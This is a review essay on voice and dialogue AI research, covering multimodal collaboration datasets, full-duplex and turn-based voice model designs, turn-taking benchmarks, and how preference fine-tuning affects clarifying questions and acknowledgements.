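The timing of a word helps show which action it refers to. If Joel's hand passes over B on the way to C, a "no" at one moment rejects B, while the same word half a second later rejects C. To learn the difference, a model needs sound and video that line up to within a fraction of a second.

*Dialogue with Robots* (Kennington, Alikhani and colleagues, 2024) turns ideas like these into a specification. The paper reports on an April 2023 workshop for researchers in robotics and spoken dialogue. Its requirements are for a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, but most would suit training recordings equally well.

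The data should be multimodal, combining speech or text with camera images and the state of the robot. It should be co-located, which means that people talk about objects in a shared environment that the robot can pick up or move. The task should be high-stakes, which here means that enough depends on the result for people to interrupt, ask for clarification and explain their decisions. It doesn't have to be dangerous, and a fast game would do. The benchmark should be user-centred, so that people feel they are working with the robot and not just giving it orders. It should also be affordable, run on different robots and come in both virtual and physical versions.

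Of these demands, ordinary recordings are least likely to meet the one for high stakes. Two people chatting on a video call can let a small misunderstanding pass, but if Mara did that while holding up a bracket, she would end up with the wrong screws.

Kennington and colleagues propose work on smaller models that learn from fewer examples, rather than calling for millions of hours of recordings of people acting together. They note that the recording equipment is complicated and that researchers have collected very little useful data with it. So even people who agree that the data is missing may disagree about whether to collect much more of it or to build models that need less.

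### What researchers have recorded so far

Earlier collections had tasks but little natural speech. In TEACh (2021), a person acting as commander tells a robot what to do in a simulated home. The two communicate by typing, and the data includes requests for clarification. Alexa Arena (2023), also a simulation, has about 3,000 tasks and 46,000 human-annotated instructions and dialogues. Kennington and colleagues regard both as starting points that fall short of their requirements.

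Proponents of this view value Alexa Arena partly because communication in it often breaks down. Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024), in *Repairs in a Block World*, complain that Alexa Arena and similar benchmarks contain so little ambiguity that people seldom need to correct anything. Both could be right, since poor software can derail a dialogue even when the request was clear.

Newer datasets include voices and faces, but the people recorded often have no task to do. Meta's Seamless Interaction dataset (2025) contains videos of pairs of people talking, with transcripts and start and end times for each turn. Chen, Veluri and colleagues (2025) used it to train a dialogue system in *AV-Dialog*, and describe its contents as mostly casual talk between strangers, the setting Skantze and Doğruöz warned about.

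Chen and colleagues tried tuning a text model to reply like the people in these recordings and in a set of older telephone calls. Another language model, acting as judge, compared the tuned model's replies with what the people had said and preferred the model's about a third of the time. The judge preferred an untuned model's replies to the human ones about two thirds of the time when that model had a few sample conversations in its instructions. Chen and colleagues blame the recordings, which have random changes of topic and little reasoning. The choice of judge may also explain part of the result, because a language model may prefer polished replies to human ones. The researchers' best system used the recordings mainly to learn when to speak, and a model trained on text to produce the replies.

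The median gap between turns in these conversations is also unusually long, at about 1.5 seconds, while most studies of conversation find a typical gap of about 0.2 seconds. Strangers may reply more slowly, or the dataset may mark the ends of turns differently. Either way, a model that imitates the dataset will learn to reply late.

For *Beyond Words*, Liao, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) collected over 2,000 split-screen conversations from public video sites, such as online meetings and news broadcasts, and kept 377. They rejected some videos because they had a lot of overlapping speech, which made them hard to transcribe. Rejecting these videos is understandable, but it removes some of the behaviour that a full-duplex model most needs to learn.

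The recordings closest to Mara and Joel's situation are probably those that Lin, Markhorst and colleagues (2026) used in *PolySLGen*. Five people play Dungeons & Dragons around a table, recorded with synchronised sound, video and three-dimensional tracking of their bodies and hands. They share a purpose and must work out together what happens next. But the dataset is only six hours long, and most of what they talk about is imaginary.

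### Whether seeing helps a model take its turn

Chen and colleagues' system takes in sound and an image of the speaker's lips every 0.04 seconds. It transcribes the words and marks the moments at which it should start speaking. To test it, they played it one side of a recorded conversation and counted how often it started within a window from two seconds before the other person's turn ended to three seconds after. About 90 percent of the human replies fell in that window. They trained versions with and without video to isolate the effect of the video.

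Liao and colleagues made a similar comparison. Their model takes ten seconds of conversation as input and selects what the listener should do next: stay silent, give a full response, or produce one of seven short reactions, such as agreement or surprise. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, as in the test of transition points.

| Test | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|
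| Chen and colleagues: replies in the normal range, clean sound | 73.2% | 74.5% |
| The same, with background noise | 70.2% | 78.3% |
| The same, with one to four other people talking | 65.8% | 78.8% |
| Liao and colleagues: full response (F1) | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Liao and colleagues: agreement (F1) | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Liao and colleagues: silence (F1) | 0.33 | 0.68 |

In clean sound, the camera improved Chen and colleagues' system by only 1.3 points. That gain is probably noise, since the system with video did better when other people were talking than when they weren't, which can't be a real advantage. The 13-point gain amid other voices is much more convincing. Chen and colleagues also report a rise from 54 to 79 percent, but that compares their system with Moshi, a different model trained differently, so it doesn't measure what vision adds.

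The system uses the camera mainly to work out whose voice to follow. It processes only lip images, not facial expressions or gestures. That is useful in a kitchen or a car, but has little bearing on the claim that people use their eyes and hands to coordinate. A five-second range is also not a demanding test of timing. A version with no sound at all scored 72.5 percent, presumably because lips usually stop moving when a turn ends. Even with clean sound, the version that used both sound and video missed the human starting time by almost 1.9 seconds on average.

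Liao and colleagues found a much larger effect, with video roughly doubling the scores. Video also helped ChatGPT-5.2, a general model with no special training. When it marked a moment for a full response, it was right 23 percent of the time with text alone and 34 percent with text and video.

The comparison may be flawed because a split-screen video also shows the person who is about to reply. If the model was given both halves, it could have learned to predict a reply from that person drawing breath or opening their mouth. Those cues are missing when a machine has to time its own replies, so some of the gain might disappear in use.

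The model also did worse on continuous conversation. On 20 complete videos, with a decision every half second, only 35 percent of the full responses it predicted were correct, compared with 68 percent on the separate clips. Each decision took an average of 1.1 seconds with video, sound and text, and less than a tenth of a second with text alone. A voice agent that needs over a second to detect an opening will miss most of them unless it can predict them.

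Groups are harder because several people could speak next. Lin and colleagues trained a model to play the Dungeon Master, the player who runs the game. From the last 20 seconds of speech and the last 2.6 seconds of everyone's movements, it generates the Dungeon Master's next words and gestures and estimates whether it is time to speak. One of its inputs is a measure of how directly each of the other players is facing the Dungeon Master:

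attention = cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the direction the player's head is facing and the direction of the Dungeon Master. A player facing the Dungeon Master scores 1, and one turned 60 degrees away scores 0.5.

The full model reached an average precision of 0.67 at predicting when the Dungeon Master should speak, while the baselines scored about 0.5, no better than chance. A simpler version that also received everyone's movements reached 0.60, so the full model's advantage over it comes from combining the movements better, not from having access to them. The measure of attention added only 0.01 to a model that already combined the movements.

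In another test, Lin and colleagues removed up to three of the four other players, and the score fell only to 0.65. They suggest the drop was small because usually only two of those players are active. It could also mean the model learned most of its timing from the Dungeon Master's own habits.

Data on the other players' movements did help the model move naturally. Without any movement data, the joints of the body it generated were on average 203 millimetres from their real positions. Data on the players who were speaking reduced this to 176 millimetres, and adding the silent players reduced it to 153. So listeners' movements contain information that their voices don't, though it has so far helped more with gestures than with turn-taking.

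### Learning from a correction

Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues tested the kind of correction that Mara makes when Joel lifts the wrong packet. They asked online workers to tell a simulated robot which of ten blocks to move and where to put it. The blocks were blank, so a description often fitted several. The robot pointed to a block before moving it, and when it pointed to the wrong one, the workers typed a correction. This produced 795 short dialogues. Later, 22 people took the robot's place and tried to follow the same instructions and corrections.

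The models received an image of the table and the text of the dialogue. Idefics2 and LLaVA are small open models that the researchers could train further, while GPT-4o was OpenAI's leading model at the time.

| Who chose the block | Correct after the first instruction | Correct after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 30% | 41% |
| LLaVA, no special training | 24% | 13% |
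| LLaVA, trained on instructions and corrections | 22% | 44% |
| Idefics2, no special training | 18% | 0% |
| Idefics2, trained only on corrections | 21% | 58% |
| Random choice | 10% | 10% |

Without special training, both small models did worse after a correction than before. After a correction, Idefics2 never found the right block, even though its first choice had been ruled out. Training on a very small amount of correction data improved it so much that it outperformed GPT-4o. This is the clearest evidence that data of this kind helps.

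However, another copy of Idefics2, trained in the same way to choose where the block should go, missed the right place by an average of 7.1 block-widths after a correction, which was worse than the 6.3 for random guesses. Training on corrections alone had apparently taught the models something about picking out a block, but not how to use corrections in general.

GPT-4o's results complicate the argument. It gained 11 points from the corrections without any special training, while people gained 7. So it may have been able to use corrections reasonably well but been bad at finding blocks from a description. Better general models could overcome that weakness in vision and spatial language without recordings of people working together. The results are from 2024, and GPT-4o is now several generations old.

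### Robots that learned without such recordings

A robot also has to cope with people talking to it while it works. *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ELLSA, a model that can do this in simulation. Once a second, the model takes in the latest sound and camera images and produces speech, movement or both. It consists of one model for speech and another for vision and movement, which share information at every layer.

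When someone asked ELLSA a general question during a task, it always recognised that it should answer and keep working. When someone told it to stop, it did so 94 percent of the time. It answered questions about its own progress, such as whether a bowl was on the table, in its gripper or already in the drawer, with about 82 percent accuracy. Talking lowered its success rate on the longest tasks from 84 to 73 percent but hardly affected the shorter ones.

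ELLSA learned all this without recordings of people cooperating. Its developers started from existing models, added robot demonstrations, and generated most of the questions and commands with speech synthesis. This is evidence against the claim that such behaviour requires recorded joint activity.

But the test covered only a small part of what Mara and Joel do. The orders to stop came from a list of ten, such as "Pause here" and "Hold it right there", and ELLSA's training included each of them 150 times in synthetic voices. The other inputs during a task were general questions and silence. Nobody tested whether ELLSA would carry on after "mm-hm" or change direction after "no, the one next to it". ELLSA works in one-second steps, so it would also have trouble identifying which packet a well-timed "no" referred to.

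Other robot models typically follow typed orders and can neither hear nor speak. Many of them build on models that learned from pictures and text on the internet. Wang and colleagues list six robot models whose average success rates on the same simulated tasks as ELLSA's ranged from 72 percent to 86 percent, with π0-FAST scoring highest. A model can evidently learn enough about objects, space and movement from pictures, text and robot demonstrations to carry out tasks in simulation. This refutes any version of the critique that says a model can't connect words to the physical world without recordings of people acting together in a shared place.

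However, a count of completed tasks doesn't measure cooperation. A robot could put every packet in the right place without noticing that the person beside it was confused or had changed their mind halfway through. Even π0-FAST failed about one attempt in seven, so people would still need to correct such a robot, and how well it takes corrections matters a good deal.

How much recorded joint activity would help probably depends on the skill. Writing contains many examples of "next to", "the other one" and "no, I meant", so a strong general model may well work out which packet Mara wants once it can see the tray. But neither writing nor demonstrations of a robot working alone show how quickly people object to a wrong movement, or how long they let a partner search before helping. To learn those things from examples, a model would need recordings of two people doing a job together, with each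 person's speech and hand movements synchronized.

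## The view that turn-based design, not data, is the limit

A turn-based model receives no input while it speaks, so even perfect recordings of two people working together would teach it little about timing. Some engineers therefore blame the design of voice systems rather than the training data.

Suppose a developer has a thousand hours of Mara and Joel talking, with each voice on its own track. Each training example for a turn-based model is a finished input followed by an output, so Mara's request would be the input and Joel's "These ones?" would be the output. Joel's "mm-hm" comes in the middle of the input, where the format has no place for it. The developer could add an example with "mm-hm" as the reply to half a request, but the turn detector would rarely start the model in time to say it.

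A similar problem arises when the machine is talking. If the user makes a sound, a separate component decides whether to cut the speech off, usually with far less information about the conversation than the model has. *Interaction Models*, which the American AI company Thinking Machines published in May 2026, presents this mismatch as its main criticism. It cites Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods tend to overtake hand-built ones as computing power grows, and concludes that the model itself should learn when to speak.

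In one of its examples, which involves no overlap, a user asks a turn-based system to count push-ups. The system agrees and then stays silent, because nothing restarts the model until the user speaks. Mara would have the same problem with "tell me when the bracket is level", and more recordings wouldn't help in either case.

But this argument doesn't apply to every fault of voice systems. A better turn detector could wait through Mara's pause, for example. The design does prevent a system from speaking during the user's turn and from reacting to events that make no sound.

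### Appending and revising

In *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management*, Kennington, Lison and Schlangen (2025) reach a similar conclusion from more than 25 years of research on incremental dialogue systems, which process each word as it arrives instead of waiting for the end of the sentence. They object that a language model can only add each new piece after the last and can't take one back, whereas a listener revises all the time.

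Their example is a speech recogniser that hears the beginning of "forty" and takes it for "four". In the framework they recommend, every recognised word is a unit, and so is every piece of meaning that the system derives from a word. The system can add a unit, revoke one that turns out to be wrong, or commit one, which guarantees that it won't revoke it later. Suppose Joel tells a voice agent what is in the tray:

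| Recogniser's best guess so far | Operation | Quantity on record |
|---|---|---|
| "I have" | Add "I", add "have" | None |
| "I have four" | Add "four" | 4 |
| "I have forty" | Revoke "four", add "forty" | 40 |
| "I have forty screws" | Add "screws", commit "forty" | 40, now final |

The system also tracks where each unit came from. The quantity 4 came from "four", so when the recogniser revokes the word, the system can drop the quantity and any plan based on it. But if the agent has already said "Okay, four", it has to correct itself aloud, as a person would. Buß and Schlangen designed a system in 2011 to do this. If it had begun to answer a question about trains to Hamm when the recogniser changed the word to "Hamburg", it would say it had made a mistake and start again.

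A developer can get a similar effect from a language model by restarting it each time the input changes. The model receives "I", then "I have", then "I have four", then "I have forty", each time from the beginning. The final answer is right, but if the model reuses no earlier work, it has to process n(n + 1)/2 words for a turn of n words, or 210 for a turn of 20. Keeping the model's internal state and supplying only the new word takes much less computation, but it leaves "four" in the sequence after "forty" has replaced it in the input.

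In practice this may not matter much. Text contains plenty of corrections like "four, sorry, forty", and a model can learn from them to disregard the earlier word. The mistake in the example also comes from the recogniser, and a model that takes in sound directly doesn't have to settle on "four" halfway through a word. The objection is stronger for output. Kennington and colleagues point out that a system can interrupt a language model's output but can't change it in response to new input. A full-duplex model partly solves this because it receives new input while it is still talking, and they call early work on such models promising.

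Their review also describes experimental evidence that design matters. In 2010, Buß and others built incremental and non-incremental versions of a system for a puzzle game. People who observed recorded dialogues rated the incremental version as more human-like and more reactive. The system managed the dialogue with hand-written rules, so a better corpus of conversation can't explain the difference.

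Kennington and colleagues still want more data. They complain that no dataset marks, word by word, when a system should act, which makes it hard to train a system to decide when to act or to test how well it decides.

### Two designs without a turn detector

The interaction model that Thinking Machines built divides time into slices of 200 milliseconds. It takes in one slice of sound, video or text, produces one slice of output, takes in the next slice, and so on. All of these go into a single sequence in order of time. Silence fills slices just as speech does, so the sequence shows how long each pause lasted. If the model took Joel's place, some of its steps would ideally look like this:

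| Input so far ends at | Most recent sound from Mara | Output for the next 0.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 seconds | Silence after "pass me the" | Silence |
| 1.8 seconds | Still silence | Silence |
| 2.8 seconds | "long screws", and the start of "so" | Start of "mm-hm" |
| 4.2 seconds | "this side?" | Silence |
| 4.4 seconds | Silence | Start of "These ones?" |

The model still alternates between input and output, but each step is only about as long as the usual gap between two people's turns. It also can still only add to its output, so if it starts "These ones?" too early, it can't take the sound back. But Mara's next words reach it within a fraction of a second, and it can stop.

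A fifth of a second is too short to answer a hard question, so the company added a second, slower model that runs in the background. If Mara asks how much weight the bracket can hold, the interaction model sends the background model the whole conversation, not just the question, and keeps talking and listening. The background model can reason at length, search the web or use other tools. As its results arrive, the interaction model brings them into the conversation at suitable moments.

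OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. GPT-Live began running ChatGPT's voice mode in July 2026. It processes incoming sound without a turn detector and chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. When a question needs a search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a text model, which at launch was GPT-5.5, and continues the conversation in the meantime.

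Uberti and Malkani say that, to save time, the system prepares the text model at the start of each call and loads the conversation into it before GPT-Live sends it a request. Outside developers gained access to GPT-Live-1, the larger of the two versions, in September 2026. They can choose which text model GPT-Live-1 uses, including one from another company, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

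GPT-Live doesn't need turns, but other parts of ChatGPT do, such as the written transcript and some safety checks, so a server works out the turns from partial transcripts and timing. Uberti and Malkani explain that the newest message stays provisional, so its words, timing and even speaker can change. Once one party has held the floor for long enough, the server makes the message final. This is close to the revoking and committing that Kennington and colleagues recommend, but OpenAI uses it for the written record, while the voice model handles the live sound.

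### How Full-Duplex-Bench works

Both companies support their claims with results from a series of tests called Full-Duplex-Bench. *FD-Bench* (Peng, Chao and colleagues, 2025) is a different benchmark, which tested three open models on 293 simulated conversations containing 1,200 interruptions. Thinking Machines labels its results "FD-bench", but the versions and tasks it lists are those of Full-Duplex-Bench.

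| Version of Full-Duplex-Bench | Speech that the system hears | What the test scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recorded conversation and synthetic speech | Waiting through pauses, backchannels, prompt replies, response to interruptions |
| 1.5 | Synthetic speech that overlaps the system's own | Whether the system answers the overlapping speech or carries on |
| 2 | A live conversation with another voice model | Fluency, following instructions, corrections, keeping track of what people refer to, safety |
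| 3 | Recorded requests with hesitations and changes of mind | Whether the system uses the right software tools and completes the task |

Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench*, based the first version on a simple measure:

takeover rate = trials in which the system takes the turn ÷ all trials

Neither silence nor a backchannel, defined here as a single word lasting less than a second, counts as taking the turn. A good system scores near 0 when the user has only paused and near 1 when the user has finished. Both scores are needed because a system that always starts talking gets a perfect score on the second.

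In recorded conversation, Moshi took the turn more than 99 percent of the time when the speaker had finished, but also 99 percent of the time when the speaker had only paused. Freeze-Omni, which has a component that predicts whether it should be speaking, took the turn in only 29 percent of the pauses, but it also failed to respond 63 percent of the times when the speaker had finished. So a model can be full-duplex and still have little ability to tell a pause from the end of a turn.

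None of the three systems in this test was good at backchannels either. Lin and colleagues compared the systems' timing with the responses of the 118 listeners in the earlier study of transition points. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no match), the systems scored between 0.95 and 0.98. The best was dGSLM, the 2023 system trained only on spoken dialogue (2,000 hours of two-channel telephone calls). This suggests that such data helps with backchannels, but evidently not enough to make a system good at them.

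The next version, *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025), tests overlap by playing a voice while the system is talking. A language model then reads the transcript and classifies what the system does next. The table shows how often three commercial systems of the time did the right thing.

| Overlapping speech | Right response | GPT-4o Realtime | Gemini Live | Nova Sonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
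| User interrupts with a new request | Answer it | 78% | 33% | 24% |
| User backchannels | Carry on | 70% | 93% | 98% |
| User talks to someone else | Carry on | 2% | 99% | 90% |
| Someone talks in the background | Carry on | 4% | 30% | 98% |
| Plain average | | 38.5% | 63.8% | 77.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime stopped talking when it heard almost any voice, on average within about a quarter of a second. Amazon's Nova Sonic seldom stopped, even when users wanted it to. Continuing to talk is the right response in three of the four situations, so a plain average across the four gives a high score to a system that ignores most interruptions.

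### What the gains show

Thinking Machines compared its model with Google and OpenAI models that rely on turn detection. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and GPT-Realtime-2.0 come from their fastest setting, with minimal reasoning.

| Measure | Interaction model | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | GPT-Realtime-2.0 | GPT-Realtime-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying (version 1) | 0.40 s | 0.57 s | 1.18 s | 0.59 s |
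| Average score for overlap (version 1.5) | 77.8 | 54.3 | 46.8 | 48.3 |
| Tasks completed (version 3) | 68% | 48% | 52% | 55% |

The interaction model's advantage in delay looks largest against GPT-Realtime-2.0, but turn-based design can't account for all of that gap, because OpenAI's previous model was twice as fast. The interaction model responds 0.17 seconds sooner than Gemini, the fastest rival, and that is still a worthwhile gain at the pace of ordinary conversation.

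The score of 77.8 is 66 percent higher than GPT-Realtime-2.0's and 43 percent higher than Gemini's, though VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* describes it as nearly double the main competitors' scores. If it is a plain average, it is about the same as Nova Sonic's in 2025, and Nova Sonic talked through 71 percent of interruptions. Thinking Machines says its model did well in all four situations, which would make it a much better conversational partner than Nova Sonic, but checking that would require the score for each situation.

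Thinking Machines' own further tests support the argument about design more directly. In one, the model must speak at the same time as the user, for example to supply the right word whenever the user slips into another language. In another, it must count repeated movements in a video. The turn-based rivals stayed silent or gave wrong answers in the video tests, and turning on their strongest reasoning did not help. The company chose tasks that suit its own design, but people might still want a voice assistant to do them.

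The most widely reported result for GPT-Live is a human comparison. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (2026) reports that raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to its turn-based predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, 75.7 percent of the time. They preferred the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2 percent of the time. Each rater had matched conversations of five to ten minutes with the systems, then judged turn-taking, interruptions and flow and gave an overall preference.

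The launch changed other things that could have affected these ratings. OpenAI remastered the nine voices and connected GPT-Live to a much stronger text model. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-Live-1 at its highest reasoning setting scored 84.2 percent, compared with 45.3 percent for Advanced Voice Mode. Someone who got better answers in a more pleasant voice might well have preferred the new system even if its timing had been the same.

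OpenAI's September release contains results that concern timing more directly. GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1, a newer turn-based model. Speak, which makes a language tutor, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80 percent less often than earlier turn-based systems. Tutoring is a demanding use because learners pause a lot while they search for words. Speak's result is also harder to attribute to better answers or nicer voices.

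Turn-based models nevertheless did better than some full-duplex ones when the test involved more than timing. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) had a voice model play a customer who changes orders and refers to things mentioned earlier. When this customer spoke quickly and interrupted, GPT-Realtime scored 4.02 out of 5 for handling corrections, and Moshi scored 2.88. GPT-Realtime also played the customer, which may have helped its score. Moshi is a much older model, so the comparison is better evidence about general ability than about design.

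*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) uses recordings of real people who hesitate, abandon requests and change details halfway through, so a system has to act on what they finally asked for. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) tested a system that pairs a full-duplex model with a slower text model, much as GPT-Live does. GPT-Realtime, with a turn detector that takes meaning into account, did best on almost every measure. The paired system often spoke during the user's hesitations, typically with something like "Okay, I am here." It usually still received the whole request because it kept listening, which is an advantage of the full-duplex design, but a user who was trying to think might not appreciate the interruptions.

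### Turn-taking as a separate module

Some engineers accept that a voice system has to listen all the time but don't think the dialogue model itself has to do it. *SoulX-Duplug* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a small module that developers can attach to an ordinary turn-based model. Every 160 milliseconds, the module transcribes the latest sound and gives it one of five labels: no speech, speech, a backchannel, a finished turn, or a pause in an unfinished turn. When Mara pauses after "pass me the", the module should label it a pause in an unfinished turn, and the dialogue model stays silent. When the module labels a turn finished, the dialogue model replies.

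The delay is easy to calculate. On average, a speaker stops halfway through a slice, which leaves 80 milliseconds of it to run. The module then needs one more slice to confirm that the speaker has stopped:

80 + 160 = 240 milliseconds

In use, Yan and colleagues measured delays of 205 milliseconds for English and 295 for Chinese. The rest of the system adds more delay because it has to write and voice a reply.

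They connected the module to a text model and a speech synthesiser and tested the combination on parts of Full-Duplex-Bench. In English, the modular system took the turn in 35 percent of pauses, compared with 62 percent for PersonaPlex, a full-duplex model that Nvidia based on Moshi. PersonaPlex replied much faster, after 0.07 seconds compared with 0.51, but a system that starts speaking so readily will often speak too soon. The modular system had the highest average score across all the turn-taking tests, at 0.81 compared with 0.79 for PersonaPlex, although PersonaPlex's average covered fewer tests.

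So a system can handle pauses and interruptions well even though its dialogue model takes in only finished turns. But the labels only signal when the dialogue model should start and stop, and none prompts it to produce a backchannel such as "mm-hm" while the user is talking. Yan and colleagues did not include the test for producing backchannels among those they chose.

Yan and colleagues also present the module as a way around the shortage of two-channel recordings, since a developer can improve the dialogue model with ordinary turn-based data. Their design reduces how much the system has to learn from two-channel recordings, but the module itself still needs them. Yan and colleagues trained it on roughly a thousand hours of English telephone calls and roughly ten thousand hours of Mandarin in the same format, which they took from a private collection because they found no suitable public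 one.

The module also depends on words. When Yan and colleagues removed the separate transcriber that supplies it with text, the module's accuracy at telling finished from unfinished turns in Chinese fell from 84 to 74 percent. Knowing when someone has finished depends partly on knowing how sentences are structured, and a model can learn a lot about that from writing.

### Separating design from data

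*How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much design matters by comparing two full-duplex models built from the same small text model and trained in the same stages on the same data. One model combines the user's audio with its own text and speech in a single stream, while the other keeps the user's audio in a separate store that it reads from as it speaks.

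In version 1.5 of Full-Duplex-Bench, the single-stream model answered 72 percent of interruptions, compared with 32 percent for the other model. This is good evidence that design can make a large difference. But when the single-stream model failed to stop for an interruption, it tended to mix the user's words into its own speech and stop making sense, while the other model usually finished its sentence coherently.

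They then kept the single-stream design and changed the training data. In each example of an interruption, the model keeps speaking for a moment before it yields. When this delay was always 0.32 seconds, the trained model answered 58 percent of interruptions. It answered 67 percent when the delay was always 0.48 seconds, and 72 percent when the delay varied between 0.32 and 0.96 seconds. So a small change in the timing of otherwise similar examples raised the share of interruptions answered by up to 14 points.

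These figures don't show that design matters three times as much as data, because the change in the data was small and all the conversations were artificial. A change from artificial to natural conversation might have had a much larger effect, or none. Both models were also full-duplex, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse a turn-based model would perform.

Slice length is another design choice that researchers can vary separately. *D2* (2026) describes full-duplex models made from turn-based ones, with slices of different lengths. One model began to reply after 0.52 seconds with 80-millisecond slices and after 1.38 seconds with 1,040-millisecond slices. It took the turn at least 99 percent of the time with both, and its responses scored slightly higher for quality with the longest slices. Developers who want fast replies may therefore have to give up a little quality, whatever data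 they use.

In their survey of full-duplex systems, Lu and colleagues also find that both training data and design affect how a system behaves. Models with nearly identical designs can handle different kinds of interaction if they were trained on different recordings, and systems trained on the same recordings can fail in different ways if their designs place the decision to speak at different points.

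Neither Thinking Machines nor OpenAI has published a comparison that separates the effect of the design from the effect of the data. The only training data that Thinking Machines describes in its announcement, some of it made with synthetic speech, is for teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-Live's architecture in any detail, and the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the training data only as a mixture of public, licensed and user-provided material. Both companies probably trained their models on a great deal of two-sided conversation, since it is hard to see how else the models would have learned when to say "mm-hm". Their results therefore show only that the combination of a new design and new data works.

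A fair test would train a turn-based model and a full-duplex model on the same recordings, but the two still wouldn't get the same information. The turn-based model's training examples would leave out Joel's "mm-hm", the exact length of Mara's pause and the moment when they spoke at once. A full-duplex model could learn from all three, so recordings of natural conversation are more useful to a developer who has already switched to a full-duplex design.

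## The view that later fine-tuning, not the corpus, is at fault

Good recordings and a full-duplex design may not be enough, because developers keep training a model after it has learned from the corpus. In this post-training, they reward replies that people or other models rate highly, and a full answer usually looks more helpful than Joel's "These ones?". Some researchers think models pick up conversational habits in pretraining and lose them in post-training. If so, adding conversation to the corpus would do little good unless developers also changed what they reward.

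### Counting the missing questions

The argument goes back to *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023). They counted three grounding acts, the things people say to make sure they understand each other. A clarifying question settles a doubt about something already said ("Do you mean the brass ones?"). A follow-up question asks for more ("What will you put on the shelf?"). An acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals understanding, and they counted it only when the message did nothing else.

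They took 300 typed conversations from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity, each with an expert, such as the teacher. At every expert turn, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the expert's next message, so the person and the model were replying to the same words. GPT-4 then labelled the acts in both messages.

On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than people's to contain a grounding act, but the gap varied a good deal. In emotional support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 28 percent of their messages and the model did so in 11 percent, and the model never asked a clarifying question. In the English lessons, both asked follow-up questions in about 12 percent of their messages.

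Frequency alone is a poor guide, since a model that asked "What do you mean?" after every message would score well and be unbearable. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also checked whether the model used each act in the same places as the person, with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In emotional support, the two parties would agree by chance on whether to ask a follow-up question about 67 percent of the time, mainly because neither usually asks one. The reported kappa of 0.12 implies that they agreed on only about 71 percent of messages. Two people doing the same task reached a kappa of 0.36.

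To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two steps. They first trained it to imitate example answers, which had no clear effect on how closely its grounding acts matched people's. They then used preference training, in which the model receives pairs of replies to the same message, one marked as better, and learns to make the better one more probable. The longer this went on, the less the model's grounding acts matched people's.

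| Agreement with a human supporter (κ) | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Mistral after example answers | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Mistral after preference training | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.01 |

For both kinds of question, most of the gap between Mistral and people existed before preference training began. Preference training then reduced follow-up questions from 20 to 16 percent of messages but raised acknowledgements from 12 to 19 percent, often in the wrong places, so it didn't simply stop the model from using grounding acts. Shaikh and colleagues didn't report how Mistral behaved before either fine-tuning step, so the experiment can't show that pretraining had taught it good habits.

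### Why a rater prefers the full answer

The preference data itself discouraged questions, which appeared in 14 percent of the preferred replies and 18 percent of the rejected ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this happens because raters usually judge a single reply, before they can see what a question would lead to.

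One example is the question "Who is the highest paid football player?" In May 2024, GPT-4's reply gave soccer players and Gemini's gave an American football player. Neither reply included a question about which sport the user meant. Suppose five people rate possible replies, and three of them have American football in mind.

| Reply | Raters who have their answer now | Raters who have it after one more exchange |
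|---|---|---|
| Names an American football player | 3 | 3 |
| Names a soccer player | 2 | 2 |
| "Do you mean American football or soccer?" | 0 | 5 |

A rater who sees only the first reply has good reason to prefer a direct answer to a clarifying question. Zhang and colleagues instead had simulated users respond to the clarifying question and judge the answer that followed. If the question and a direct answer did equally well, the direct answer won, which discouraged pointless questions. Training three small models on these judgments instead of the usual ratings improved the match between the models' answers and the ones users wanted by 4 to 5 percent. Each model had the same pretraining in both conditions, so the gain came from post-training alone.

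It is harder to say how many questions a model should ask. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of real conversations with chatbots and found that users clarified in 6 percent of turns and the models in 2 percent. But people playing the assistant in a separate collection of conversations also clarified in only 2 percent of turns. The models differed more clearly from these human assistants in how often they gave more than the user had asked for, which the models did in 45 percent of their turns and the human assistants in 5 percent.

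Shaikh and colleagues also partly blame the corpus. They cite evidence that models tend to follow instructions even before anyone trains them to, probably because the web contains so many instructional articles.

### The same model before and after

A direct test of this view compares a model that has only had pretraining (a base model) with its post-trained version. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared seven such pairs of open models in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. They had each model write the human user's next message in typed conversations from five collections.

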